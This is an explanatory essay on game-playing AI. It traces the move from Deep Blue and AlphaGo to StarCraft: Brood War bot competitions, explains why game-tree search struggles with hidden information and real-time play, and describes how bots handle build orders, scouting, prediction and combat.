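Kramnik, who had taken the world title from Kasparov in 2000, could easily have won the first of these matches. He led 3–1 after four games, then lost two in a row. Over all three matches the programs scored 11 points to the humans' 9, which would not prove much by itself, but the programs kept improving while the humans did not. In 2005 the British grandmaster Michael Adams lost heavily to the machine Hydra. Newborn considered this perhaps the first match in which a program crushed a top grandmaster.

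In 2006, Kramnik lost the last major match between a person and a chess program. Newborn had planned to write a book about such matches, but changed his mind when he saw that the only interesting question left was which program was best. Later, programs running on phones could beat the strongest players, so McCarthy was right that champion-level chess required far less computing power than Deep Blue had used.

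A machine beat the champion in 1997, but it took roughly another decade to establish that machines would do so reliably. Seirawan's other prediction also came true, since chess players now use computers to prepare their openings and check their games.

### Looking for a game that search could not win

If fast search was enough for chess, researchers who wanted a harder test needed a game where it was not. In August 1997, the *Science News* feature *Silicon Champions of the Game* (Peterson, 1997) asked what would come next now that computers had conquered checkers and chess. A paper at a workshop that year on the match's significance was titled "Chess Isn't Tough Enough", according to the contents list of AAAI's *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov* (1997).

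Go was the obvious candidate. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. The rules are simple, and both players see the whole board, as in chess. But McCarthy counted up to 361 possible moves in a Go position, against about 40 in chess, so a program cannot examine them all and still look far ahead. Go positions are also hard to score. A chess program can start by counting the pieces, but in Go, whether a group of stones is safe may depend on moves far in the future.

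Go programs were still very weak. A weaker Go player can start with extra stones on the board as a handicap, usually no more than nine. In 1998 very strong players could beat programs that started with 25 to 30. In July 1997 The New York Times quoted the astrophysicist Piet Hut as saying that it might take a hundred years, or even longer, for a computer to beat humans at Go. People have since cited this as the expert view of the time, but Hut was a Go enthusiast, not an AI researcher. John McCarthy, who did work on AI, gave no date. He wrote that programs could not play Go well until they could divide the board into parts as people do, and that nobody knew how to make them do it.

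Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chip designer, was much more optimistic. In his 2007 article *Cracking GO*, he correctly predicted that a machine would reach champion level at Go within ten years, though he expected it to do so by searching intensively, much as Deep Blue had.

Poker was a different kind of alternative to chess because players cannot see one another's cards, so a poker program has to reason about what its opponents might hold and has to bluff. But poker players still take turns, and on each turn they can only fold, call or raise. Real-time strategy games also hide information, but they have neither turns nor a short list of options.

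### From Buro's call to the first StarCraft competition

The case for real-time strategy came from Michael Buro, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta. He knew what it was like to finish off a board game. In August 1997, three months after Kasparov's defeat, his program Logistello had beaten the world champion at Othello 6–0. In 2003 he published a call for research on real-time strategy games. Ontañón and colleagues list the six challenges that he and other early researchers identified:

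- managing resources;
- making decisions under uncertainty;
- reasoning about space and time;
- collaborating with other programs;
- modelling opponents and learning from them;
- planning in real time against an opponent.

Chess programs had won without most of these. Deep Blue had no economy to manage and no hidden information to guess at, and its team modelled the opponent for it. Part of the list's appeal was that it also fit many practical problems fairly well. Ontañón and colleagues describe real-time strategy games as a simpler version of problems such as road traffic, finance and weather forecasting, in which people also have to act on incomplete information while conditions keep changing. Researchers have taken up some items more than others, and a decade after Buro's call hardly anyone had worked on collaboration.

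Buro's group first wrote its own game, called Open RTS or ORTS, and the university hosted competitions in it from 2006 to 2009. Because the game was purpose-built, programs could connect to it directly. But ORTS had no professional players, so winning the competition showed only that a program was better than the other programs.

In 2009 programmers outside Blizzard released BWAPI, which let a program play the commercial game. They had reverse engineered how Brood War stored its data. In *A History of Starcraft AI Competitions (and UAlbertaBot)*, David Churchill, who wrote a bot at the University of Alberta and later ran the main competition, credits BWAPI with making a proper StarCraft contest possible.

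Ben Weber organised the first StarCraft AI competition in 2010 at the University of California, Santa Cruz, as part of the conference on Artificial Intelligence and Interactive Digital Entertainment (AIIDE). It had 26 entrants and four tournaments, each closer to the real game than the last. The first was a battle between small groups of units on flat ground, and the second added more complicated terrain. The third was a simplified game with only Protoss, no late-game units and no fog of war. The fourth was the full game. Weber had to start every game by hand on two laptops, so there was time for only about 60 games, according to *StarCraft AI Competitions, Bots and Tournament Manager Software* (Čertický, Churchill and colleagues).

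Only two bots entered the second of the simplified tournaments. The third shows why the fog of war matters. Its winner, MimicBot, copied whatever its opponent built and looked for chances to get slightly richer. It could do this only because it could see the opponent's base. A team from Berkeley won the full-game tournament with a bot called Overmind. From 2011, the AIIDE competition dropped the simplified tournaments and kept only the full game.

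### Why Brood War?

Real-time strategy games were common by 2010, and Brood War was already twelve years old. It had several practical advantages over the others.

Blizzard and years of professional play had already balanced StarCraft's three races well, so researchers did not have to. If one race were much stronger than the others, a competition would mostly reward the programmers who picked it.

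The same was true of the maps. In 2010 another conference competition, Computational Intelligence in Games (CIG), used maps made for the event. These crashed the terrain-analysis software that many bots relied on, so often that the organisers could not name a winner. The next year they switched to standard maps that people had already tested. AIIDE also took its maps from expert human tournaments.

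Brood War also had professional players, which was its biggest advantage over ORTS and its closest parallel with chess. A machine could be tested against them as Deep Blue had been against Kasparov. Because there were also strong amateurs and many grades of player below the professionals, researchers could measure progress long before a bot was ready to play a champion.

Brood War players had saved a very large number of their games as replays, small files from which StarCraft reconstructs everything that happened. Researchers gathered these into datasets, much as the Deep Blue team had done with grandmaster games, but the replays were harder to use than chess records. In 2013, Ontañón and colleagues still considered it an open problem how a program could learn from them automatically.

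None of this would have mattered much without an interface that let programs play the game. Churchill writes that people always ask why the AIIDE competition does not use StarCraft II, and he gives BWAPI, the programming interface for Brood War, as the reason. StarCraft II had no equivalent at first. Blizzard later released an official interface, but when Churchill was writing it still could not do everything the competition required.

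The annual competitions then became another reason to choose Brood War. Šustr and colleagues point out that a researcher with a new method could enter a bot and compare it directly with everyone else's. By then, students at universities in several countries were also writing bots for their courses. Brood War was therefore partly a convenient choice. Researchers had good reasons to think that it was much harder than chess, but they never showed that it was harder than other real-time strategy games.

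### AlphaGo and the forecasts for StarCraft

Programs beat top professionals at Go before they did at StarCraft. From 2006, Go programs improved considerably with a method called Monte Carlo tree search. The program plays many quick, partly random games from a position to the end and counts how often each side wins, instead of scoring the position with a formula. It then spends more time on the moves that are doing well. By 2013 the best programs could beat a professional if given four extra stones at the start.

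In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1 in Seoul with no handicap. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), experts in computer games had expected even grandmaster-level play to be at least ten years away.

AlphaGo combined Monte Carlo tree search with neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting large numbers of internal weights. DeepMind built it in stages:

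1. One network learned from the games of strong human players to predict their next move. AlphaGo could then concentrate on the few moves that such players might choose, and largely ignore the rest.
2. That network played against earlier versions of itself, and DeepMind's training method strengthened the choices that led to wins. This is self-play.
3. Another network learned from the self-play games to estimate who would win from a given position. It served as an evaluation function, which nobody had to write by hand.
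4. During a match, the tree search used both networks, together with quick games played to the end, to choose a move.

Lee's defeat settled several of the arguments from 1997. Hut had suggested that this would take a hundred years, and it took less than nineteen. McCarthy had said that a Go program would have to ignore most moves, and AlphaGo did. He had also said that it would have to divide the board into parts. DeepMind never programmed AlphaGo to do so, though the networks may have learned something similar. Simon and Munakata had wanted programs to learn patterns from published games and their own play, which describes stages one to three well. McDermott's forecast was less accurate. He had seen no big breakthroughs coming, and he gave neural networks as an example of an overhyped idea that he thought had turned out to be just another useful technique.

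The main ideas behind AlphaGo were not new. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) credits a 1997 paper, from the year of Hut's remark, with self-play training for Go, and a 1999 paper with using a neural network to narrow down the moves. Nobody had tried these ideas on anything like AlphaGo's scale. Most Go researchers outside DeepMind had not expected a champion-level program soon. As with Deep Blue, the people building the machine had a better idea of how close it was.

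AlphaGo also beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in 2017. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games and won 89 of 100 games against the version that had played Ke Jie. A related program, AlphaZero, applied the method to chess. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, the strongest conventional chess program, it won 155 and lost 6. Poker programs reached expert level in two-player games in 2017, and by 2020 a program had beaten five top professionals at the same table.

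Šustr and colleagues wrote in January 2018 that researchers were turning to real-time strategy games after the successes in Go and poker. DeepMind, Facebook and Microsoft had all expressed interest in StarCraft, which until then had mostly been a subject for universities and hobbyists.

In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when a program would be able to beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time, working from video of the screen. The median answer, published in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, was about six years, or 2022. AlphaStar beat two professionals at StarCraft II much sooner, in December 2018, although it received data directly from the game instead of watching the screen. Only a year earlier, Song Byung-gu had beaten the bots he played at Brood War.

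## Why could Deep Blue's method not be used for StarCraft?

The chessboard was fully visible to Deep Blue, and the position did not change while it searched. In Brood War, the fog of war hides part of the map, and the game keeps running while a player decides. Ontañón and colleagues also note that in real-time strategy games, unlike chess, both players move at once, actions take time, chance decides some outcomes, and there are vastly more possible states and actions. They conclude that game-tree search cannot work on such games without some simplification.

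Researchers soon found ways to handle simultaneous moves and chance, and the game's size is less of a problem than it looks from the figures. Hidden information is a more serious obstacle because it is hard to deal with even in a tiny game.

### Simultaneous moves

Minimax assumes that players take turns. In Brood War, both players can give orders in the same frame, each without knowing the other's order. A search tree built from turns has to put one player first, which distorts the result. Churchill and Buro, in *Portfolio Greedy Search and Simulation for Large-Scale Combat in StarCraft*, give the example of two badly damaged units within range of each other. If both fire at once, both die, but if the program lets one go first, that unit kills the other and survives. Their program therefore waits until both sides have chosen before it applies either order. This prevents one unit from killing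 the other before it can fire, but the player placed second in the tree still chooses knowing the other's order.

The exact way to handle simultaneous moves is to treat every position as a table, with one player's options as the rows and the other's as the columns, and solve it. The answer is often a set of probabilities, as in rock-paper-scissors, where the only safe strategy is to play each option a third of the time. Solving these tables is slow, even though Saffidine, Finnsson and Buro (2012), in *Alpha-Beta Pruning for Games with Simultaneous Moves*, adapted Deep Blue's kind of pruning to them. They tested the method on a card game in which both players reveal a card at the same moment and the higher card wins a prize. With seven cards each and no pruning, a laptop took 247 seconds to search 2.6 million positions, and spent three quarters of that time on the tables.

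In *Fast Heuristic Search for RTS Game Combat Scenarios*, Churchill, Saffidine and Buro (2012) gave up exactness for speed when searching StarCraft fights. Their search still had the players take turns, but it varied who went first at different points in the tree. This is a reasonable compromise because a position's true value always lies between its values with each player going first. But the search cannot produce a strategy that randomizes its choices, which they note good play can require even when two units fight two others and none can move.

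### Actions that take time

A chess move takes effect at once, but actions in Brood War take time. A Dragoon has to reload after firing, and a Zealot sent across the map arrives much later. The players' decisions therefore overlap, and the levels of the search tree no longer alternate regularly between them. In *Experiments with Game Tree Search in Real-Time Strategy Games*, Ontañón (2012) organised the tree by game time instead. A player gets a level whenever one of their units is free to act, and when every unit is busy the program simulates the game forward. This saves work because the search can skip every frame in which there is nothing to decide.

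The larger problem is how far ahead a program has to look. Deep Blue's 12 plies covered six moves by each side, but 12 frames of Brood War last half a second. Uriarte and Ontañón (2014), in *High-Level Representations for Game-Tree Search in RTS Games*, put the shortest training time for any unit at 300 frames. A search of only 12 frames would include what a soldier costs in minerals but not the finished soldier, so the program would never buy one unless its evaluation function gave credit for unfinished units. An expansion takes far longer to pay for itself.

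### A clock that does not wait

Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes choosing its bishop move in game 2, which is more than half the length of a typical Brood War game. A StarCraft program has only 42 milliseconds before the next frame, and if it searches for longer, the position will have changed by the time it finds a good move.

Ontañón's solution was to search from the position the program expects when it next has to give an order, and to spread the work over the frames before that. Units are often busy carrying out earlier orders, which makes this easier. But the search has to share computing time with the rest of the bot. The 2011 competition allowed 50 milliseconds of computing per frame, and Churchill and colleagues limited their combat search to five milliseconds.

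Search also needs a fast copy of the game in which to try out moves. Deep Blue had one in its chips, since the rules of chess are short and public. StarCraft's source code is not public, and the game is too slow to use. According to Churchill and Buro, BWAPI can run it at about 800 frames a second at most, so in the time of one frame a program could look ahead about 34 frames along a single line of play. A search may need to try tens of thousands of moves in that time. Churchill and Buro wrote a simplified combat simulator, SparCraft, which handles millions of unit actions a second but leaves out the fog of war, collisions between units and some of the more complex weapons.

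### Chance

Chance is probably the smallest of the obstacles. When a shot may hit or miss, a program can search both outcomes and average their scores, weighted by probability, as backgammon programs do with dice. This adds work, because ten uncertain shots have 2^10, or 1,024, possible combinations of hits and misses.

### Size

Ontañón and colleagues estimate the number of possible StarCraft positions from unit locations alone. A 128-by-128 map has 16,384 squares and may hold as many as 400 units. If each unit can stand on any square, there are 16,384^400, or about 10^1685, possible arrangements, compared with around 10^50 positions in chess.

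One estimate of StarCraft's branching factor starts with the number of actions each unit can take. A Terran Supply Depot can only stay idle, while a Ghost, a specialist soldier, has up to 43 possible actions, assuming that units move in only eight directions and have at most 16 enemies in range. Typical units have 20 to 30 options, but many are reloading or otherwise busy at any moment, so the estimate uses ten per unit. A program can give a separate order to each of its 50 to 200 units in the same frame, which gives an estimated branching factor of 10^50 to 10^200. A 25-minute game at 24 frames a second lasts 36,000 frames.

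| | Chess | Brood War |
|---|---|---|
| Options at each step (b) | about 35 | 10^50 to 10^200 |
| Steps in a game (d) | about 80 | about 36,000 |
| Possible games (b^d) | about 10^123 | 10^1,800,000 to 10^7,200,000 |

At 126 million positions a second, Deep Blue examined about 23 billion positions in a three-minute search. In one StarCraft frame it would have managed about 5 million. That is enough to try every combined order for six units with ten options each (a million combinations), but not for seven (ten million), and it leaves almost no positions for the opponent's replies or the next frame. Even a full three-minute search would cover only ten units. Alpha-beta pruning does not remove the need to try every combined order, because the machine still has to examine at least one reply to each of its own options.

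### Do the counts exaggerate the difficulty?

The estimate of 10^1685 possible StarCraft positions counts two positions as different if two identical Marines have swapped places. If all 400 units were identical, ignoring such swaps would reduce the estimate to about 10^817. The estimate also leaves out damage, energy and what each unit is doing, and including these would raise it.

The number of positions also does not predict which games machines will master first. Ontañón and colleagues give about 10^80 positions for two-player poker with unlimited bets and 10^170 for Go, yet machines mastered Go first. AlphaGo needed to examine only a tiny fraction of Go's positions.

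The branching factor is even more misleading, because most of the 10^50 combined orders differ in ways that don't matter, such as whether an idle Marine at the back steps left. People also play very well with far fewer orders. A player at 300 APM gives about 7,500 orders in 25 minutes, or one every five frames. If each is a choice among 500 possibilities, ten for each of 50 units, a whole game has about 10^20,000 possible sequences of orders. That is still far too many to search completely, but the exponent is about ninety times smaller than in the lowest estimate for a machine.

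Ten units with five possible actions each have almost 10 million combined orders, as Ontañón (2017) notes in *Combinatorial Multi-armed Bandits for Real-Time Strategy Games*. His method starts by assuming that the value of a combined order is roughly the sum of what each unit contributes, which leaves the program only 50 separate actions to assess. The assumption is false when units affect one another, for example when ten Marines all shoot at a Zergling that one of them could have killed. The program therefore uses it only to pick promising combinations, then tests those as a whole. In a small, simplified strategy game, the method's advantage over the alternatives grew as the number of options rose.

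Human players think in plans. A player decides to attack the enemy's new base, and the movements of thirty units follow from that decision. Ontañón and colleagues put the time scale at about three minutes for strategic decisions, thirty seconds for tactics, and one second for controlling single units. A 25-minute game therefore has room for only about eight strategic decisions, fewer than a chess player makes in a game. If the number of possibilities were the only problem, Deep Blue's method might have worked with a good enough set of plans.

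### Why hidden information breaks ordinary search

In a much smaller hypothetical game, Red must either attack or expand without seeing whether Blue has spent the last few minutes' income on soldiers or workers. The percentages below are invented and give Red's chance of winning.

| | Blue has soldiers | Blue has workers |
|---|---|---|
| Red attacks | 20% | 80% |
| Red expands | 60% | 40% |

If a player's opponent has bought soldiers, attacking the opponent's base usually fails, and the player does better to expand and get richer. If the opponent has bought workers, attacking usually wins, while expanding leaves the player slightly behind.

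Red's best action depends on p, the probability Red assigns to Blue having soldiers. Attacking wins 80 − 60p per cent of the time and expanding wins 40 + 20p per cent. The two are equal when p is one half, so Red should attack if p is lower than that and otherwise expand. A chess player never needs to estimate a probability like p, because the whole board is visible.

But p depends on what Blue expects Red to do. If Red always attacks, Blue will learn to choose soldiers and Red will win 20 per cent of games. If Red always expands, Blue will learn to choose workers and Red will win 40 per cent. Red can do better by attacking at random one time in four. Red then wins ¼ × 20 + ¾ × 60 = 50 per cent of games against soldiers and ¼ × 80 + ¾ × 40 = 50 per cent against workers, so Blue cannot reduce Red's win rate any further. Blue's best strategy is to choose soldiers at random half the time. These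 strategies form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

Ordinary search doesn't find this strategy. Minimax scores each move as if Blue could see it before replying, so attacking gets 20 and expanding gets 40. The program therefore expands every time, and Blue can exploit that. The same mistake does more harm in some other games. *Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games* (2023) works through a tiny game of Battleship in which the search scores moves as if the opponent knew where the player's ship is. Every line of play then ends in defeat within two turns, so all options look equally bad and the program plays at random.

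A program could instead consider each possibility separately and average the results. If Blue has soldiers, Red should expand, which wins 60 per cent of the time. If Blue has workers, Red should attack, which wins 80 per cent of the time. Red can also wait a minute and then decide. If soldiers and workers are equally likely, the program scores waiting at 70, because it assumes that Red will make the right choice in each case. But after a minute Red still cannot see Blue's base, so it has to do the same thing in both cases. *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (2024) calls this error "strategy fusion". The error also makes scouting look worthless, because the program already assumes that Red will find out what Blue has, when a scout would in fact raise Red's chances from 50 to 70 per cent.

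Even correct scores are not enough to find the best strategy. When Blue plays the equilibrium strategy, attacking and expanding both score exactly 50, so Red cannot work out from the scores that it should attack one time in four. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) shows the same problem in a version of rock-paper-scissors where games involving scissors count double. The best strategy is to play rock 40 per cent of the time, paper 40 and scissors 20, but all three are worth zero, so a search that looks one step ahead and compares their values cannot recover the proportions. With hidden information, the value of an action can depend on how often the player takes it, whereas the value of a chess position does not depend on how often a player chooses to go there.

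This also gives players a reason to bluff. When Blue has only workers, Blue wants Red to expand, since Red then wins 40 per cent of games instead of 80. Blue should therefore post a few soldiers where Red's scout will see them. If Red knows that Blue does this, Red learns less from seeing a few soldiers, so the value of scouting depends on how the opponent behaves when being scouted.

Brown and colleagues made search work in games with hidden information by including the players' beliefs in each position. In a game where each player holds one of 52 cards, a position consists of everything both players have seen plus 104 probabilities, one for each card each player might hold. Their program beat a top professional at two-player poker. In Brood War, the equivalent would be a probability for every army and set of buildings the opponent might have, in every place they might be, so bots need cruder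 ways of guessing.

Fog of War chess shows how much difficulty hidden information adds. It uses the ordinary chess pieces, but players see only the squares that their own pieces occupy or could move to. Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, calculate that a player often cannot tell which of a million positions is the real one, and sometimes which of a billion. Keeping track of what one player knows about the other's knowledge is harder still. Two-player poker has at most about 1.6 million combinations of hidden cards, which fit in a computer's memory, but the corresponding set in Fog of War chess can reach 10^18.

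Their program, Obscuro, keeps a list of all the positions that fit what it has seen and samples a few hundred of them for each move. It then computes an approximate equilibrium, using an ordinary chess engine to score positions, and sometimes chooses at random among its best two or three moves. It ignores positions that both players can rule out, provided each also knows that the other can. This shortcut is not always sound in theory, but it works well in practice. Obscuro scored 85 per cent over 1,000 games against the previous best program and beat the top-ranked human. Search can therefore handle hidden information, but this result came 28 years after Deep Blue, in a game that still has turns, 64 squares and time to think. Zhang and Sandholm note that the strong programs for games with even more hidden information, including StarCraft II, had relied on learning without search.

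### Where search still works

Search does much better on parts of Brood War where little is hidden and few units are involved. Churchill and colleagues adapted alpha-beta search to fights of up to eight units a side. It beat the fixed rules that bots commonly used and took under five milliseconds per decision. Bots also use search to plan build orders, because the opponent can hardly interfere in the first minutes.

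Larger fights need some of the shortcuts that people use. Stanescu, Barriga and Buro (2014), in *Hierarchical Adversarial Search Applied to Real-Time Strategy Games*, compare their program to an army, where the top commander does not direct individual soldiers. One layer assigns groups of units to tasks, such as defending a base, and another works out each fight separately. Splitting twelve units with ten options each into three separate fights of four reduces the combined orders to consider from 10^12 to 30,000. The program handled up to 72 units a side in 40 milliseconds. Churchill and Buro handled 50 a side by limiting the search to choosing which of a few ready-made scripts each unit should follow. With four scripts and 50 units, one pass takes 200 trials, while trying every combination would take 4^50.

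These results came from the simulator, where both sides see everything. Churchill, Lin and Synnaeve (2017), in *An Analysis of Model-Based Heuristic Search Techniques for StarCraft Combat Scenarios*, later ran the script-choosing search in the real game. It beat other methods only in the kinds of fight the simulator reproduced accurately.

Uriarte and Ontañón applied search to something closer to a whole game. They divided the map into regions, treated all units of one type in a region as a single group, and let each group move to a neighbouring region, attack or wait. The program searched every 400 frames, or about 17 seconds, and controlled a Terran army against StarCraft's built-in computer opponent. They turned off the fog of war and paused the game during each search, which removed two of the main obstacles. The best version finished ahead on StarCraft's score for units destroyed in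 39 of 40 games. But an older version of the same bot, which followed hand-written rules, finished ahead in all 40, by an average margin nearly twice as large.

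## How does a Brood War bot play?

No bot can search Brood War the way Deep Blue searched chess, so programmers divide the game into smaller jobs and use a different method for each. Most of these methods are simple, and a bot has to run them repeatedly during the game.

### One frame

BWAPI, the library that connects a bot to Brood War, reads the game's data directly from the program's memory and writes orders back into it, as the organisers of the AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition (2015) explain. Once per frame it calls the bot's onFrame function, according to the tutorial *BWAPI and BWMirror (Java)*. The function collects the positions and health of the units in view, decides what to do and issues orders, such as telling one Dragoon to shoot one Marine. In the settings most competitions use, an order takes effect about three frames later, or an eighth of a second.

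A program that can read the game's memory could read the whole map, but by default BWAPI gives a bot only what its own units can see and hides any enemy unit that has gone back into the fog. Competition rules forbid bots from changing this setting.

The rules also limit how long a bot may think. GIST's *2023 Rules* (2023), written by a South Korean institute for the competition at the Conference on Games, ask that each call take no more than 42 milliseconds, the length of one frame. A bot loses the game at once if:

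- one frame takes more than 10 seconds;
- ten frames take more than 1 second each;
- 320 frames take more than 55 milliseconds each.

A 25-minute game has about 36,000 frames, so a bot can run slightly late in almost one per cent of them without losing. Few bots come near the limits. In the 2015 AIIDE competition, time-outs decided 318 of 20,788 games, and bots crashed in 1,351.

The best bots use very little of the time they are allowed. Competition software runs each game as fast as the two bots can play it, not at normal speed. Stardust, a Protoss bot, won 1,291 of its 1,350 games in the 2021 AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition. Its games averaged 11 minutes 45 seconds on the game's clock but took about two minutes to run, or roughly 7 milliseconds a frame for both bots and the game together. Deep Blue used all its time to search deeper, but most of what Stardust does is not search.

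### Strategy, tactics and unit control

Programmers usually divide a bot into three levels by time scale: strategy (minutes), tactics (about half a minute) and unit control (about a second). Strategy covers what to build and which units to make, and tactics covers where groups of units go and when they attack.

Ontañón and colleagues compared the source code of seven bots and found that their programmers had simplified the game in two ways. They arranged decisions in levels, so that a decision at one level becomes the goal of the level below. If the strategy level decides on an early attack, the tactical level only has to work out how to get the soldiers there. They also split the work by subject, with separate modules for mining, scouting, building and fighting. UAlbertaBot, the University of Alberta's bot, does both. Its production manager decides what to make next and passes any building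 to a building manager, while other modules run the workers and the scout independently.

Separate modules can conflict, for example when two need the same worker or the same 100 minerals. BroodwarBotQ auctions units, with modules bidding according to how useful a unit would be to them. BTHAI gives minerals to whichever module requests them first, which is easy to program but can leave the bot short of soldiers because it has just bought an upgrade. In AIUR, one module divides the money and determines what the others build. CherryPi, a bot from Facebook's AI researchers, uses a "blackboard", a shared store where modules post information such as the current build order (Danthe3rd, *Releasing CherryVis*, 2019).

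Most of the seven bots followed a script for strategy, their highest level of decision-making, but their units reacted to events as they happened.

### Scripts and searches for build orders

A bot with a scripted build order works down the list and produces each item when it has enough resources. This is reasonable for the first few minutes and lets a programmer copy openings that professionals have refined over years, but the script doesn't help once the enemy has killed half the bot's workers.

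UAlbertaBot uses search instead. Its programmers give it a goal, such as a certain number of Zealots, and it looks for the order of purchases that reaches the goal soonest. The search skips the frames when the player is only saving up, since there is nothing to decide, and jumps to the moment when the player can afford the next item. It also records the time of the fastest complete plan found so far and drops any other plan as soon as it becomes slower, much as alpha-beta pruning drops chess moves.

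The best order depends on the goal, as a simplified example shows. A player has 50 minerals and four workers that together bring in 4 minerals a second. A fifth worker costs 50 minerals, takes 12.5 seconds to train and adds 1 mineral a second. Collecting the 150 minerals for a Gateway takes 25 seconds if the player saves, and 32.5 if the player buys the worker first. Collecting the minerals for ten Zealots, at 100 each, takes 237.5 seconds if the player saves, and 202.5 if the player buys the worker first. A real search also has to track supply, gas and which buildings are free, but it compares plans in the same way.

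In 2011 UAlbertaBot used a search to plan all its economic build orders during its games, and it came second in the AIIDE competition. The search finds the quickest way to reach a goal but doesn't choose the goal, so a person still has to pick one, such as getting Zealots early.

### Maps

Human players can see at a glance that a ramp is the only way into a base, but a bot starts with a grid of small squares, each marked as walkable or not. Most leading bots have used a library called BWTA to divide the grid into regions joined by choke points, narrow passages where a small force can hold off a large one.

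BWTA uses a method by Luke Perkins. The program draws a Voronoi diagram, a set of lines through the open ground on which every point is equally far from the nearest obstacles on either side. It then removes the branches that run into corners. The remaining lines follow the paths an army might take, and the places where a line comes closest to the walls are choke points. Programs normally do this before the game because it takes too long during play.

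Once a bot has found the choke points, it can post its army at one or close one off with buildings, which players call walling. A wall gives the player time to train more soldiers. Michal Čertický wrote the conditions that a wall must meet as a set of logical constraints and had a general-purpose solver find positions for the buildings.

### Scouting and keeping track of the enemy

BWAPI gives a bot no information about units that have disappeared into the fog, so the bot has to keep its own records. Buildings are easy to track because they rarely move. LastOrder, a Zerg bot from the Chinese video company Bilibili, records each enemy building when it first sees it and keeps the record until the building is destroyed. Without this record, the bot would act as though the enemy base had vanished whenever its scout died.

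Armies are harder to track. Weber and colleagues used a set of guesses, called particles, about where a unit might be after it went out of sight, and moved them in straight lines. Ontañón and colleagues describe this method in their survey but found hardly any other published work on the problem by 2013, and much research assumed that the bot could see everything.

Bots also lose track of the last few enemy buildings. In 2015, 3.5 per cent of AIIDE games ran to the one-hour limit, mostly games involving the weakest bots. The organisers attributed this to bots that had clearly won but could not find the remaining buildings to finish the game.

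Some reactions to scouting are simple rules. The AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition's *McRave Survey* reports that McRave, then a new Protoss bot, would build a flying detector called an Observer if it saw the enemy preparing Dark Templar or Lurkers, which attack while invisible. McRave also scored each enemy unit type and used the scores to decide what to produce.

Bots do not always win more often when they identify their opponent's opening. Jay Scott, who writes the bot Steamhammer and a blog on Brood War programs, examined the records kept by bots in the 2023 AIIDE competition. In *AIIDE 2023*, he found that the Zerg bot Microwave won 43 per cent of its recorded games against Stardust when it failed to identify Stardust's opening, and 14 per cent overall. Scott doubted that scouting hurt Microwave much. He guessed that scouts failed more often when the two bases were far apart, which would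 also have given Microwave more time to prepare.

### Predicting the enemy's plan

Another approach is to estimate what the enemy is likely to do from past games. Ben Weber, who organised the first competition, and Michael Mateas turned each player's side of a recorded game into a row of numbers, labelled the rows by strategy, and trained programs to predict the label. Gabriel Synnaeve and Pierre Bessière used the same replays but had a program group similar openings by itself, then calculated how likely each was given the buildings seen so far. Ethan Dereszynski and colleagues estimated how likely each building was to follow the ones before it.

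These methods differ in their details, but the probabilistic ones rest on Bayes' rule, which says how much a piece of evidence should change an estimate. Suppose that 30 per cent of Protoss players on some map attack early. Of those who do, 90 per cent have a second Gateway by the third minute, and of those who don't, 30 per cent have one. A scout sees a second Gateway. The probability of an early attack is now

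(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.27 / 0.48, or about 56 per cent.

This is the kind of probability that Red needed in the invented game of soldiers and workers. The estimate depends on the enemy behaving like the players in the replays, and many bots don't. Copying what professionals build has a similar problem. Xu, Kuang and colleagues, who created LastOrder, point out in *Macro Action Selection with Deep Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft* (2018) that a professional's build order may be wrong for a bot because the bot controls its units so differently.

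### Fighting or retreating

Many bots decide whether to attack by simulating the fight. Using simple rules, the program plays out a few seconds of combat between its own units in the area and the enemy units it knows about, then checks which units survive. If its own side does well, the squad attacks. Otherwise it retreats. The bot Stardust does this with a modified version of a small simulator called FAP, according to its author, bmnielsen, in *Stardust*.

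A simulation predicts the outcome of a fight better than a headcount because small advantages grow during it. If five Marines fight four, each Marine dies after seven hits, and each side concentrates its fire, then it is four against three after two volleys and four against two after three. After seven volleys, the larger side has three Marines left and the smaller side has none. A simulator can also account for mixed armies and differences in range, which a headcount cannot. UAlbertaBot relied on a headcount in 2011 and later switched to simulation.

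The simulation's predictions are only as accurate as its rules. UAlbertaBot's simulation left out an upgrade that lets Dragoons shoot further, and in a 2015 exhibition game against a strong human player the bot repeatedly walked its Marines into range. In another game, its opponent kept pace with the number of Zealots it built. The simulation kept predicting a loss, so the bot's army moved back and forth outside the enemy base to no effect. A third bot, tscmoo, had just won the competition with a clever simulator. When it predicted that its Hydralisks (Zerg soldiers that shoot) would lose, they ran off in different directions, and the scattered army was much weaker than it would have been together. The prediction was probably correct, but the simulator didn't account for how running away would affect the next fight.

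### Steering units and the Berkeley Overmind

Bots commonly use potential fields to control units during a fight. Each thing on the map exerts an imaginary force on the unit, and the unit moves in the direction of the total force. Targets attract it, and enemies that can hit it push it away, more strongly the closer it gets. The combined push at each spot estimates how dangerous that spot is. If a lone enemy worker is nearby with no defenders, the unit moves toward the worker. If four Marines arrive, their combined push outweighs the worker's pull, and the unit turns away without any planning by the program.

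Overmind, the Berkeley bot that won the full-game tournament in 2010, used potential fields to steer Mutalisks. These are fast Zerg flyers that can attack without slowing down, so a program that gives each one a new order many times a second can use them far more effectively than a person would. Overmind held off early attacks with Zerglings while it built up a flock of Mutalisks, which it then used to keep the enemy in its base.

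Potential fields have two main weaknesses. They contain many numbers that someone has to tune, such as how strongly a Marine should repel a Mutalisk, and they don't look ahead, so a unit can get stuck where the forces cancel out. Overmind, however, lost its advantage because programmers realised after the 2010 competition that an early rush could beat it fairly easily, before its Mutalisks were ready. In 2011 the Berkeley team entered a Terran bot instead, which came seventh.

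### Choosing an opening from past games

Any one opening has a counter, so a bot that always plays the same way is easy to beat. From 2012 the AIIDE competition let bots save information to disk. A bot can write files during a game and read them once every bot has played every other bot on the current map. It can use these files to record which openings have worked against which opponent. AIUR's win rate rose from about 63 per cent after 20 rounds of the 2015 competition to 73 per cent after 90.

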